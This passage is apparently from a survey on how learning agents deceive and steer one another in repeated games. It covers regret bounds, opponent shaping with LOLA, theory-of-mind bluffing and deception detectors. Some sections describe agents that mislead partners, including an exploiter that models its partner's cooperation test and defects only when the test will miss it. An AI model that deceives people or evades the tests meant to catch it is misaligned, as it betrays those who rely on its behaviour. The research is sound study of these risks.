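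Elimination fails if the opponent randomises. Suppose that after a certain history, the opponent would guess tails 50% of the time under one rule and 60% under another. A single guess gives almost no evidence about which rule the opponent is using. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide her plays between learning which machine is best and profiting from it.

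Here each candidate rule is one machine, or "arm". For each rule, the optimizer calculates the sequence of 2m actions that would earn the most in its second half if the opponent followed that rule. To pull the arm, it plays the sequence and records what it earned in the second half. The first m actions replace everything in the opponent's memory, so the result doesn't depend on earlier trials. A standard bandit algorithm then selects which sequence to try next, and plays the highest-earning ones increasingly often.

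If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the list contains N rules, including the true one, the optimizer's expected total is at least

½ × (best possible total) − O(√(N · m · T) + m).

The factor of one half comes from using every second block to prepare the opponent's memory. The square root represents the points lost while learning, and O(…) leaves out a constant multiplier. With ten rules and a memory of five, the square root is about 224 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.22 points a round, which could easily exceed the gain from deception. Over a million rounds, it is about 7,071, or less than 0.01 points a round.

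The proof also assumes a "blank" action that gives both players zero and, when repeated m times, returns the opponent to its starting state. Few real situations offer one. A seller who stops making offers for several weeks may lose sales, and the buyer may wonder why she stopped. A blank action matters most if the opponent is worth exploiting only in its starting state, because the optimizer can use the action to return it there. Otherwise the method needs the action less than the assumption suggests. Without one, the best plan might earn more in the first m rounds than in any later block, but by at most m points, and the guarantee already allows for a loss of that order.

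The assumption that the opponent has limited memory is harder to drop. If the opponent remembered every round, the optimizer couldn't overwrite that history, and each trial would affect all later ones.

### An opponent whose payoffs are unknown

Knowing that an opponent is a no-regret learner is of limited use if the optimizer doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves this with two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. In the version below, each cell lists three payoffs in order: the optimizer's, that of a learner that always prefers Right, and that of a learner that wants to match the optimizer.

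| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0; 0; 1 | 0; 0.1; 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 1; 0; 0 | 0.1; 1; 1 |

The optimizer can earn at most 0.1 a round against the learner that prefers Right, by playing Bottom every time. Against the matching learner, it could earn almost 0.5 a round by playing Top slightly more than half the time, because the learner would then settle on Left.

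The optimizer can find out which learner it faces only by playing Top often enough for a matching learner to react. But it loses 0.1 each time it plays Top against a learner that prefers Right, so to do well against that learner, it must play Bottom in nearly every round. The matching learner can then play Right throughout with almost no regret, because Right is its best reply to Bottom. The optimizer sees the same behaviour from both learners, and it loses almost 0.4 a round against the matching one for the whole game.

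Zhang and colleagues prove that for every optimizer, some no-regret learner causes a loss of this kind in one of the two games. They choose the learner after the optimizer is fixed, so they can pick one that ignores slightly more experimental moves than that optimizer is likely to make. A learner that wasn't designed with the optimizer in mind may reveal more.

Some learning rules do reveal the learner's preferences. Suppose a learner has two actions and, after each round, shifts towards the one that would have earned more in that round. The direction of each shift shows which action it prefers against the optimizer's last strategy. If the optimizer also has two actions, it can search for the mix of them at which the learner's preference switches. Halving the range of possible mixes ten times locates that point to within a thousandth. Zhang and colleagues also study a learner that uses stochastic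 mirror ascent, in which the size of each shift in probabilities depends on the payoffs. If the optimizer knows the full update rule, including the step sizes, it can play each of its own actions repeatedly and estimate the learner's relative payoffs from the size of the shifts, averaging out any noise. Outside advice might replace some of these experiments. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs but receives advice about its algorithm.

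After exploring, the optimizer commits to a fixed strategy and leaves a safety margin, as the seller did in the previous section when she lied about 45% of her bad items instead of 50%. A margin of d costs her roughly d per round, and a buyer with regret R can then refuse only about R/d times. Leaving out constants, her total loss is

d · T + R/d,

which is smallest when d = √(R/T) and then equals 2√(R · T). If T is 10,000 and R is 100, she loses about 0.2 a round. If T is a million and R is 1,000, she loses about 0.06. Zhang and colleagues show that no optimizer can improve much on this rate.

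This strategy only approaches the Stackelberg value. To earn more than that through deception, the optimizer would also have to predict how the learner reacts to a planned change in behaviour.

### When a test changes the opponent

An optimizer can't reset a learner with a full memory between tests. The learner keeps every test in its record, as Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) emphasise in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*. Suppose an optimizer has played Top for 1,000 rounds against ERM. To see how the learner responds to an even mix of Top and Bottom, the optimizer has to play Bottom for the next 1,000 rounds. Testing a mix with only a quarter Top takes another 2,000 rounds of Bottom, and returning to the even mix then takes 2,000 rounds of Top. Each test lengthens the history, so the next large change in the mix takes more rounds.

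Earlier work that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite shows that the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg value this way can grow exponentially with the number of the learner's actions. They propose that the optimizer make only small changes to its record and keep those that help. Under some conditions on the payoffs, this finds a strategy that no small change would improve much, and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Higher precision still takes very many rounds, and a very different strategy might be much better. In security games, however, a strategy that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.

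Testing a lie is riskier than testing a price, because the buyer may leave. The seller from the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.9, and her buyer trusts her until he catches her in a lie, after which he never buys again. She doesn't know whether he catches every lie or none, and she can't find out without lying.

As before, a single lie earns her 1 and risks honest sales worth 4.5, so on its own it pays only if the chance of detection is below 22%. But a lie that goes unnoticed also tells her that she can lie about every later bad item, which is worth another 4.5. If p is the chance that he catches lies, her expected gain from the test is

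1 + 4.5(1 − p) − 4.5p,

which is positive whenever p is below 61%. At p = 50%, a seller who ignores the value of information stays honest, while one who takes it into account lies on the first bad item. Half of the sellers in her position then lose their customer. With fewer rounds left, the information is worth less, but so are the sales at risk.

Simulations in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) also show that planning around what a test will reveal takes time to produce a benefit. In these games, a leader tries to influence a follower by changing the follower's payoffs while learning what the follower values. A policy that considered later rounds generally did better than one that maximised the immediate expected payoff, provided the game lasted long enough. The leader's tests could also give the follower an opportunity to deceive the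 leader. The paper warns that a follower who is also learning could deliberately reject good offers, so that the leader underestimates how much the follower values them and offers more.

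## Which learners cannot be misled for profit?

In the three-action game, the build-up and switch earned the optimizer about 900 points. The learner still had almost no regret, because no single action played throughout would have done much better. But in the roughly 450 rounds when the learner played Right, the optimizer always played Bottom. Playing Middle in just those rounds would have earned the learner 1 point each time instead of 0, or about 450 more points in total.

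### Regretting each action separately

Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind. It is the most that the learner could have gained by following a replacement rule π, such as "play Middle whenever you would have played Right":

S = max over π of [ u_L(a₁, π(b₁)) + … + u_L(a_T, π(b_T)) ] − [ u_L(a₁, b₁) + … + u_L(a_T, b_T) ].

A learner is no-swap-regret if S/T shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer playing against such a learner cannot average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value, even if the optimizer adapts to everything the learner does.

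We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action and averaging the optimizer's play within each group. If another action would have done clearly better against that average, the learner would have gained by switching to it throughout the group. Such groups can contain only a small share of the rounds, because the learner's swap regret is small. So in almost all rounds, the learner's action was a best response to the optimizer's average play in that group. The optimizer could have announced that average as a mixed strategy and received the same response, so it can't have earned more than the Stackelberg value per round in those groups.

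In the three-action game, the optimizer can profit only while the learner plays Right. It then earns 2 for each Bottom and loses 2 for each Top. By replacing Right with Middle, the learner would gain 1 for each Bottom and lose 1 for each Top. The optimizer's total profit is therefore at most twice the learner's swap regret. The build-up and switch reaches this limit, with a swap regret of 450 and a profit of 900. Against a learner whose swap regret never exceeded 50, no plan could earn more than 100.

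Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build a no-swap-regret learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each of its actions. The copy for Right weights each round by the probability that the learner played Right, and suggests what to play instead. The learner then chooses probabilities that would stay the same if it replaced each action with its copy's suggestion. Over T rounds with N actions, its swap regret is at most on the order of √(T · N · log N). For three actions, ignoring constants, that is about 57 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.06 a round, and 1,800 points over a million rounds, or 0.002 a round.

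### When ordinary no-regret learning is enough

Deng and colleagues give two other conditions under which an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. In both, the learner only needs to be no-regret.

One condition is that the game is constant-sum, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as when they divide a fixed pot. The earlier argument for zero-sum games applies here too.

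The other condition is that the learner has only two actions. A buyer who can accept or refuse has three replacement rules. He can turn every acceptance into a refusal, turn every refusal into an acceptance, or do both. Ordinary regret covers the first two rules, because they amount to always refusing and always accepting. Doing both gains exactly the sum of what those two rules gain, so if his ordinary regret is small, his swap regret must be small too.

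If Left is removed from the three-action game, the optimizer finishes with zero points. The learner now plays Right during the build-up, so the optimizer loses 2 points in each of the first 500 rounds, whereas it lost nothing in the build-up when the learner could play Left. Switching to Bottom wins back those 1,000 points over the next 500 rounds.

Neither condition protects ERM, which is not a no-regret rule and can lose every round of the coin-guessing game even with only two actions.

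### Would a weaker guarantee do?

Mansour and colleagues prove that nothing weaker than no-swap-regret protects a learner in every game. Suppose that on some sequence of payoffs a learning rule has swap regret S, and let π be the replacement rule that would have gained it the most. They build a game in which the optimizer can reproduce that sequence and earns half of what the learner would have gained by following π:

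u_O(a, b) = ½ × [ u_L(a, π(b)) − u_L(a, b) ].

An optimizer that announces its strategy earns at most zero, because a learner that best-responds gains nothing by switching. The optimizer earns S/2 if it reproduces the bad sequence instead. The Right column of the three-action game has the same form with payoffs four times as large, so the optimizer earns 2S there.

The rules that allow no long-run bonus in any game are therefore exactly the no-swap-regret rules. A learner with high swap regret may still be safe in a particular game, but someone could design another game in which it isn't.

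This answer no longer holds if the learner has private information, such as what an item is worth to her as a bidder. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation, or type, doesn't always protect the learner. Each type can group the rounds differently, so over a long game the optimizer can in effect show different types different average strategies, which it couldn't do by announcing a single strategy.

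They prove that a stricter condition, based on polytope swap regret, is sufficient. Polytope swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every type. The running time of their algorithm depends on the number of plans, which grows quickly. Three actions and ten types allow 59,049 plans. They conjecture that the stricter condition is also necessary, but do not prove it.

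### A receiver who learns what messages are worth

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends these results from actions to messages. In each round, the receiver uses his past experience to choose a reply to every possible message. The sender then decides how her message will depend on the state, observes the state and sends the message. She makes no binding announcement, and she may know the receiver's learning rule and his current replies. The receiver doesn't need to know how common each state is or what the sender wants.

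The repeated seller's game illustrates the limit. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 items are good, and the buyer accepts g good items and b bad ones. The buyer scores g − 2b points, and would have scored zero by always refusing. If his regret is at most R, then 2b − g is at most R, so b is at most (g + R)/2. Since g can't exceed 5,000, the seller makes at most 7,500 + R/2 sales. If R is 100, that is 7,550 sales, or 0.755 per item, compared with her Stackelberg value of 0.75.

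A seller might try to do better by earning the buyer's trust and then exploiting it. Suppose the buyer accepts the items the seller calls good as long as his total payoff from accepting them is not negative, and that half the items are good both before and after the seller changes her behaviour.

| Seller's plan for 10,000 items | Sales | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 5,000 | 5,000 |
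| Lies about half of the bad items throughout | 7,500 | 0 |
| Tells the truth about 5,000 items, then calls everything good | 7,500 | 0 |

The seller who changes her behaviour does deceive the buyer. After 7,500 items, his record shows that 75% of the items she called good were good, although the rate has been only 50% since she changed. But she lost as many sales by being honest earlier as she gains by lying later, and she does only as well as she would have by lying at a steady, openly announced rate.

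Low ordinary regret is enough to protect the buyer because he has only two actions, but it may not be enough for a learner with more. Lin and Chen construct a persuasion problem in which a sender earns significantly more than her Stackelberg value against a mean-based receiver. To rule this out, the receiver must have low swap regret for each message separately. In their proof, they treat the sender's message and the action recommended by the receiver's algorithm as a single, longer message. If the receiver couldn't have gained much by departing from those recommendations, then following them is close to a best response. The sender can therefore earn only slightly more than she would against a receiver who best-responds exactly.

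A learning receiver responds to what the sender has done rather than what she announces, so cheap talk and persuasion with commitment become the same problem in Lin and Chen's model.

The sender's possible losses are larger than her possible gains. If the receiver's average swap regret is δ, she can exceed her Stackelberg value by at most order δ, but she may fall short of it by order √δ. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, she could gain at most 0.01 but lose 0.1. The loss can be larger because a receiver with an average regret of 0.01 may still make a mistake of size 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds, and each mistake may reduce the sender's payoff by a whole point.

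### What a protected learner can still lose

The buyer in the table gained nothing from 7,500 purchases, but he would have gained 5,000 points from an honest seller. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, but the learner may still earn very little when the optimizer earns that value.

A learner can sometimes do better by hiding what it wants. As the previous section described, some no-regret learners can hold an optimizer's payoff well below the Stackelberg value when the optimizer doesn't know their payoffs. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found a way for an optimizer to steer learners without knowing their payoffs, provided the learners keep their regret low over every stretch of the game. Such learners must respond quickly to each change in the optimizer's play, so they have less room to hide their preferences.

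The theorems also concern averages over many rounds of similar importance. A seller who tells the truth about 9,999 cheap items and lies about a house can ruin a buyer even though the buyer's average regret per transaction is tiny. Long-run guarantees would have helped the receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment little in the decisive period.

Finally, the learner needs enough feedback to estimate how well its other actions would have done. Lin and Chen allow for receivers who learn only their own payoff after each round, but a buyer who never discovers that an item was faulty can't tell that not buying it would have been better.

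### Reasoning about the other's motives

The no-regret buyer does not take into account why the seller told the truth for so long, but a player with a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, can. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates such players in a small market where the buyer is the one with something to hide.

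The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The buyer gains the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not the values, and then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one of the fruits. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. They play only once, so the buyer has a single chance to mislead the seller.

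Each player assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it.

| Level | Player | Reasoning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Ignores the seller's inferences | Picks the fruit with the higher immediate gain |
| 0 | Seller | Takes that choice at face value | Charges more for the fruit the buyer seems to like |
| 1 | Buyer | Anticipates the seller's inference | Sometimes picks the fruit it likes less |
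| 2 | Seller | Expects such tricks | Ignores choices that reveal nothing |
| 3 | Buyer | Anticipates the seller's suspicion | Finds little room for further tricks |

Suppose the buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0. The orange is nine steps away and the apple is one. In a simplified version in which players always choose their best option, a level −1 buyer walks to the orange and gains 1. The level 0 seller infers that only a buyer who values the orange above 9 would walk that far, and charges just under 9 for the next orange, so the buyer gains about 2 in all. A level 1 buyer eats the apple instead and loses 1. The seller then believes the buyer values the apple at between 1 and 10, and charges 4.75 for the orange. The buyer gains 4.25 in all, more than twice as much as the honest level −1 buyer.

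Alon and colleagues find the same bluff in their simulations, where choices are partly random. When the apple is at most two steps away, the level 1 buyer picks it almost regardless of its preferences. When the apple is seven steps away, the level 1 buyer must value it above about 7.5 to pick it more than half the time, whereas the threshold for a level −1 buyer is 7. This makes the seller underestimate how much the buyer likes the apple.

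The level 2 seller knows that every level 1 buyer picks the apple when it is very close, so it learns nothing from that choice and gives both fruits the same price. In the simplified example, it charges 5 for the orange, and the bluffing buyer still gains 4. Scepticism corrects the seller's false belief but can't recover the information an honest choice would have revealed. If a buyer walks to the distant fruit, however, the sceptical seller treats this as even stronger evidence of preference than the naive seller would, because a level 1 buyer walks that far only for a fruit it really likes.

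A level 3 buyer can add only small tricks, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise behaves much like a level 1 buyer. Deeper reasoning therefore has diminishing returns in this market, while the computation it requires keeps growing. If a player considers ten possible models of its opponent, each extra level multiplies the number of planning problems by ten.

### What excess suspicion costs

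A sceptic can also lose by suspecting partners who aren't deceiving it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The simplest senders are either random or threshold senders. A random sender ignores the receiver's replies. A threshold sender starts by offering nothing, then raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. A level 0 receiver tries to work out which kind it faces. It refuses a threshold sender's low offers until they improve, but it accepts any offer above its own minimum from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer.

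A level 1 sender exploits this policy by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. A threshold sender would almost never start so high, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops bargaining. The sender then offers the bare minimum for the rest of the game. A level 2 receiver recognises the trick and refuses low offers to look like a receiver with a higher minimum. It earns more than a level 0 receiver would.

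The same suspicion hurts the level 2 receiver against simpler senders. It takes an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level 0 receiver, because it first has to rule out a trick. It does worse against threshold senders. Their very low offers don't match what it expects from a cunning sender faking randomness, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of the offers. A threshold sender improves its offers only when they are refused, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake. A less sophisticated receiver would have refused and got a better deal.

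These losses depend partly on how Alon and colleagues designed the receiver. It assumes that any sender who isn't random reasons exactly one level below it. They suggest letting it consider senders at several levels, which would require more computation. The result also depends on how predictably the senders behave. When Alon and colleagues made all the players' choices much noisier, the level 2 receiver stopped treating random offers as a deliberate trick and interpreted them as a strategic sender's clumsy play. They propose the model as an explanation of paranoid thinking, but the evidence so far comes from simulated players, not patients.

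Suspicion did pay in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, but there four out of five senders were people with a reason to deceive.

### Detecting a trick without understanding it

A player that can't reason as deeply as its opponent may still notice that something is wrong. The level 0 receiver doesn't notice because it compares only the likelihoods of a few explanations. If a random sender chooses among ten possible offers, each sequence of eight has a probability of one in 100 million. Eight identical low offers are as likely as any varied sequence, so the receiver doesn't count them as evidence against a random sender. But only ten of the 100 million sequences repeat a single offer, so a receiver that checked for such patterns would have good reason to be suspicious.

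Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, add a check of this kind to a player's ordinary reasoning. The player compares its opponent's behaviour with what its model of the opponent predicts. If they differ too much, it stops relying on the model and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even though staying looks more profitable at that moment. The threat to leave can deter a more sophisticated opponent who knows about it. (Agents that punish broken agreements in the board game Diplomacy, which a later section covers, rely on a similar threat.)

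Alon and colleagues test the method in the repeated ultimatum game and in a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the payoffs. They report that it made outcomes more equal and reduced exploitation by the more sophisticated player. They acknowledge that an opponent can learn to manipulate the detector, although the opponent then has less freedom to exploit the player. They also note that an oversensitive detector would flag deception where there is none.

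The repeated seller's game shows how hard it can be to set such a detector. Suppose the buyer's only rule is to leave permanently once the seller has called a certain number of items in a row good. An honest seller will eventually trigger this rule by chance, since half of her items are good. A dishonest seller who knows the rule can avoid triggering it by calling an item bad just before she reaches the limit.

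| Run of "good" labels that makes the buyer leave | Average number of items before an honest seller loses him | Largest share of items a dishonest seller can sell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 62 | 80% |
| 10 | 2,046 | 90% |

This buyer could hold a dishonest seller to 75% of items only by abandoning honest sellers after an average of 30 items. A no-regret buyer achieves roughly the same limit without ever leaving.

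## What happens when every player is learning?

In most of the games so far, at least one player followed a fixed learning rule that its opponent could study and plan against. When both players keep adjusting to each other, the reward for an action drifts as the other player's policy changes, a problem machine learning researchers call non-stationarity. For example, the payoff of a lie depends on how much the listener currently believes the speaker, which earlier lies have already changed. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) note in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* that the usual proofs that reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy assume rewards that depend only on the agent's own actions, so they give no guarantee here.

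### A lesson that expires

In the earlier one-round game, each lie costs the seller half the value of a sale. In equilibrium, she calls half of her bad items good, and the buyer accepts half of the items she calls good. If he instead accepts with probability p, a lie earns her p − 0.5 more than the truth.

Suppose both players adjust after each batch of items instead of working out the equilibrium. The seller changes her lying rate by p − 0.5, the current gain from a lie. The buyer then sees her new rate, q, and changes his acceptance rate by 0.5 − q.

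| Batch | Seller's lying rate | Buyer's acceptance rate | Gain from a lie | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 0 | He finds her mostly honest and accepts more |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 0.2 | She finds that lies pay and lies more |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | She lies still more, and he starts to doubt her |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 0 | He accepts even less |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | −0.2 | She finds that lies lose money and lies less |
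| 6 | 50% | 30% | −0.2 | She becomes mostly honest, and he accepts more |

Batch 7 is the same as batch 1, and the cycle repeats. In batches 2 and 3 the seller learns that lying is profitable. This is true at the time, but by batch 5 the same lie loses as much as it used to gain, because of what she did after learning it. If she had stopped learning after batch 3, she would have kept applying a rule that worked only with a trusting buyer.

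Over a full cycle, both rates average 50%, the same as in equilibrium, although the players never stay there. If both players adjust simultaneously instead of taking turns, the swings grow until one rate reaches 0% or 100%.

Play settles if one player's best choice stops depending on the other's. When a lie costs the seller more than a sale is worth, the seller drifts towards always being honest and the buyer towards always trusting the seller, and neither then has a reason to change. When more than two thirds of the items are good, the buyer gains by accepting everything, even from a seller who never admits that an item is bad. The seller then settles on lying about every bad item, and the buyer keeps accepting them all.

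### Anticipating the partner's next step

Each time the seller in the table adjusts, she treats the buyer's acceptance rate as fixed, so she never allows for his reaction. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) proposed LOLA, a method that lets an agent take such reactions into account. Later work on influencing another agent's learning, known as opponent shaping, builds on LOLA.

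Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, takes small steps uphill on its own payoff:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹.

Here ∇₁V¹ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in θ¹ raises V¹ fastest, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take a step of the same kind, Δθ² = η ∇₂V², and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). This adds a term to the update:

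θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The factor ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V² comes from differentiating through agent 2's learning step and measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's next update. An agent that only predicted its opponent's next policy and chose a best reply would leave this second factor out.

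The seller's game shows what the extra term does. Suppose the buyer now adjusts more slowly, by a tenth of the difference between 0.5 and her lying rate. Each additional percentage point of lying then lowers his next acceptance rate by a tenth of a point. That reduces the seller's sales, since she calls a share (1 + q)/2 of all items good. If she applies the LOLA update, she raises her lying rate only while

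p − 0.5 > 0.1 × (1 + q).

The cycle now dies down. The seller ends up lying about half of her bad items, while the buyer accepts 65% of the time. One more lie would gain her 0.15, but she holds back because it would teach him to trust her less. She earns about 0.36 per item, compared with 0.25 in the one-round equilibrium. The buyer still gains nothing on average.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1. If both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. The agents could remember only the previous round, and their discount factor was 0.96.

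| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average payoff | Second agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | LOLA that expects a LOLA opponent | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two naive learners almost always ended in mutual defection. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a separate set of 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for naive learners. The probability for LOLA agents fell to 66% when they had to estimate the gradients from sampled play.

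When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would have, although the LOLA agent gained more. It can achieve this without misleading its partner. A tit-for-tat player openly rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so its partner can learn accurately how it will respond.

In these tests, the LOLA agent could read its opponent's policy directly. Foerster and colleagues also tried a harder game in which two neural networks move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. Naive agents took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues expected that other methods could exploit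 LOLA agents in turn.

### Steering a partner for or against its interest

The LOLA update uses V² only to predict what the partner will learn and gives no weight to the partner's welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does well by teaching its partner to cooperate, which also benefits the partner. In the three-action game, the optimizer profited by making the learner misjudge Middle. Whether an agent that can shape its partner's learning helps that partner therefore depends on the game and on what the agent wants.

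*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews agents that influence one another more directly, by adding to or subtracting from one another's rewards. Several experiments had found that such agents cooperate better. In a game called Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, so a group that takes too many ends up with none. Agents that can reward one another for restraint may learn to preserve the supply.

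Chelărescu points out that an agent with an unlimited budget for gifts could use the same mechanism to keep the apples for itself. It could reward the others for exploring less, so that they learned to leave most of the apples alone. The others would receive real gifts, but they would be wrong about what that policy was worth to them once the gifts stopped.

The review reports no experiment in which an agent learned to do this. Its argument rests on the mechanism and on warnings in the papers it covers, so it shows that agents could deceive, but not how often they would. It also discusses a remedy in which agents probe one another's policies and permanently label anyone they catch misbehaving. But Chelărescu warns that deceptive behaviour may depend on circumstances when everyone is learning at once. For example, the seller in the six-batch cycle would pass a test in batch 1 but fail it in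 batch 4, and a permanent label applied then would be out of date by batch 6.

Clifton and Riché's simulation in *Towards cooperation in learning games* comes closer to a contest over when to deceive. They built an agent that expects its partner to learn a policy that maximises the two players' combined payoff. The agent can't see the partner's policy, so after every 20 rounds it uses the partner's actions to test the hypothesis that the partner is cooperating. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the agent spends the next 20 rounds minimising the partner's payoff.

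They then built an exploiter that runs a copy of this test on its own actions. It defects when it predicts that the test will miss the defection, and otherwise cooperates. The exploiter deceives through its actions, since it tries to look like a cooperative learner while taking extra payoffs. The table gives average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma. A strict test rejects cooperation on weaker evidence than a lenient one does.

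| Tester | Partner | Tester's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Another lenient tester | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Lenient | Exploiter that expects a lenient test | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict | Another strict tester | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Strict | Exploiter that expects a strict test | −1.03 | −1.41 |
| Strict | Exploiter that expects a lenient test | −0.91 | −1.81 |

The exploiter did well against a lenient test that it had modelled correctly, and very badly when it took a strict test for a lenient one. Strictness had a price too, because two strict testers punished each other for defections that hadn't happened. (Each figure is an average of ten runs with a standard error of up to 0.1, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

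In longer runs, every pairing converged to mutual cooperation. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter eventually anticipated punishment whenever it considered defecting. Its gain was therefore limited to the early rounds, when the tester still knew little about it. Clifton and Riché programmed the exploiter's rule for when to defect. It learned only how to cooperate, how to be selfish and how its behaviour would look under the test.

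### How learning agents come to use messages

In these examples, the players influence each other mostly through their actions. When learning agents also exchange messages, they have to learn what the messages mean, and the sender may have a reason to change that meaning. Condorelli and Furlan studied this with Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender's ideal action is higher than the receiver's by a bias b.

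Their sender sees one of six equally likely states between 0 and 1 and picks one of six messages. The receiver then picks one of 11 actions. Both start with random estimates. The sender keeps an estimate of what each message earns in each state, and the receiver keeps one of what each action earns after each message. After a reward r, an agent updates the estimate Q for the choice it made:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (r − Q).

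After 23 further updates, a reward makes up less than 1% of an estimate, so the estimates mostly reflect the partner's recent behavior. The agents try many options at first and gradually settle on those with the highest estimates.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Every run in the main set-up converged, usually within a million rounds. Most ended at a Nash equilibrium, and in the others an agent could have gained almost nothing by changing only its own strategy. The messages carried less information as the bias increased. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they were about as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium of this version of the game.

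Earlier attempts to train agents with conflicting interests to communicate had mostly failed. Condorelli and Furlan name *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and co-authors, as an important exception. Its neural-network agents learned to communicate in a version of the game played on a circle. No one has fully described that version's equilibria, so Condorelli and Furlan used the original game, where they could compare what their agents learned with the theory.

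The agents' messages begin as arbitrary symbols with no accepted meaning, so by Sobel's definition they can't be lies at first, but they can still mislead a receiver. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan observe that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver even where, in theory, it shouldn't be able to.

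Agents with conflicting interests don't always settle. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, pair a similar learning sender with a receiver who always knows the sender's current policy and best-responds to it. Their example is a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts who learn to interpret its advice faster than the algorithm changes that advice.

When the two sides want the same thing, learning does settle. In simulations with 21 states, the sender always ended up with a highly informative set of messages, even when it started by babbling. The final policies achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit of communication. When the sender prefers higher actions, Calvano and colleagues prove that learning cannot settle on any of the usual equilibria if this bias exceeds a small threshold. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender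 used the same few messages for all the highest states and kept changing the messages it used for lower ones.

In this cycle, the sender in each low state finds that it gets a higher action by using the message for a slightly higher state. As this happens in state after state, the message that used to mean the lowest state falls out of use, except in occasional random experiments. These experiments are equally likely in every state, so the receiver learns to treat the message as uninformative and responds with an action near the middle. That action appeals to a sender in a state near the middle, so it starts using the old message with a new meaning, and the cycle continues.

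The sender exaggerates constantly, but the receiver keeps up with each change and is not fooled on average. Both sides earn more than they would in the best equilibrium of the one-round game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that misaligned interests limit how detailed learned messages can be, whatever the architecture. That limit applies to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues' sender conveys more detail because it never reaches one.

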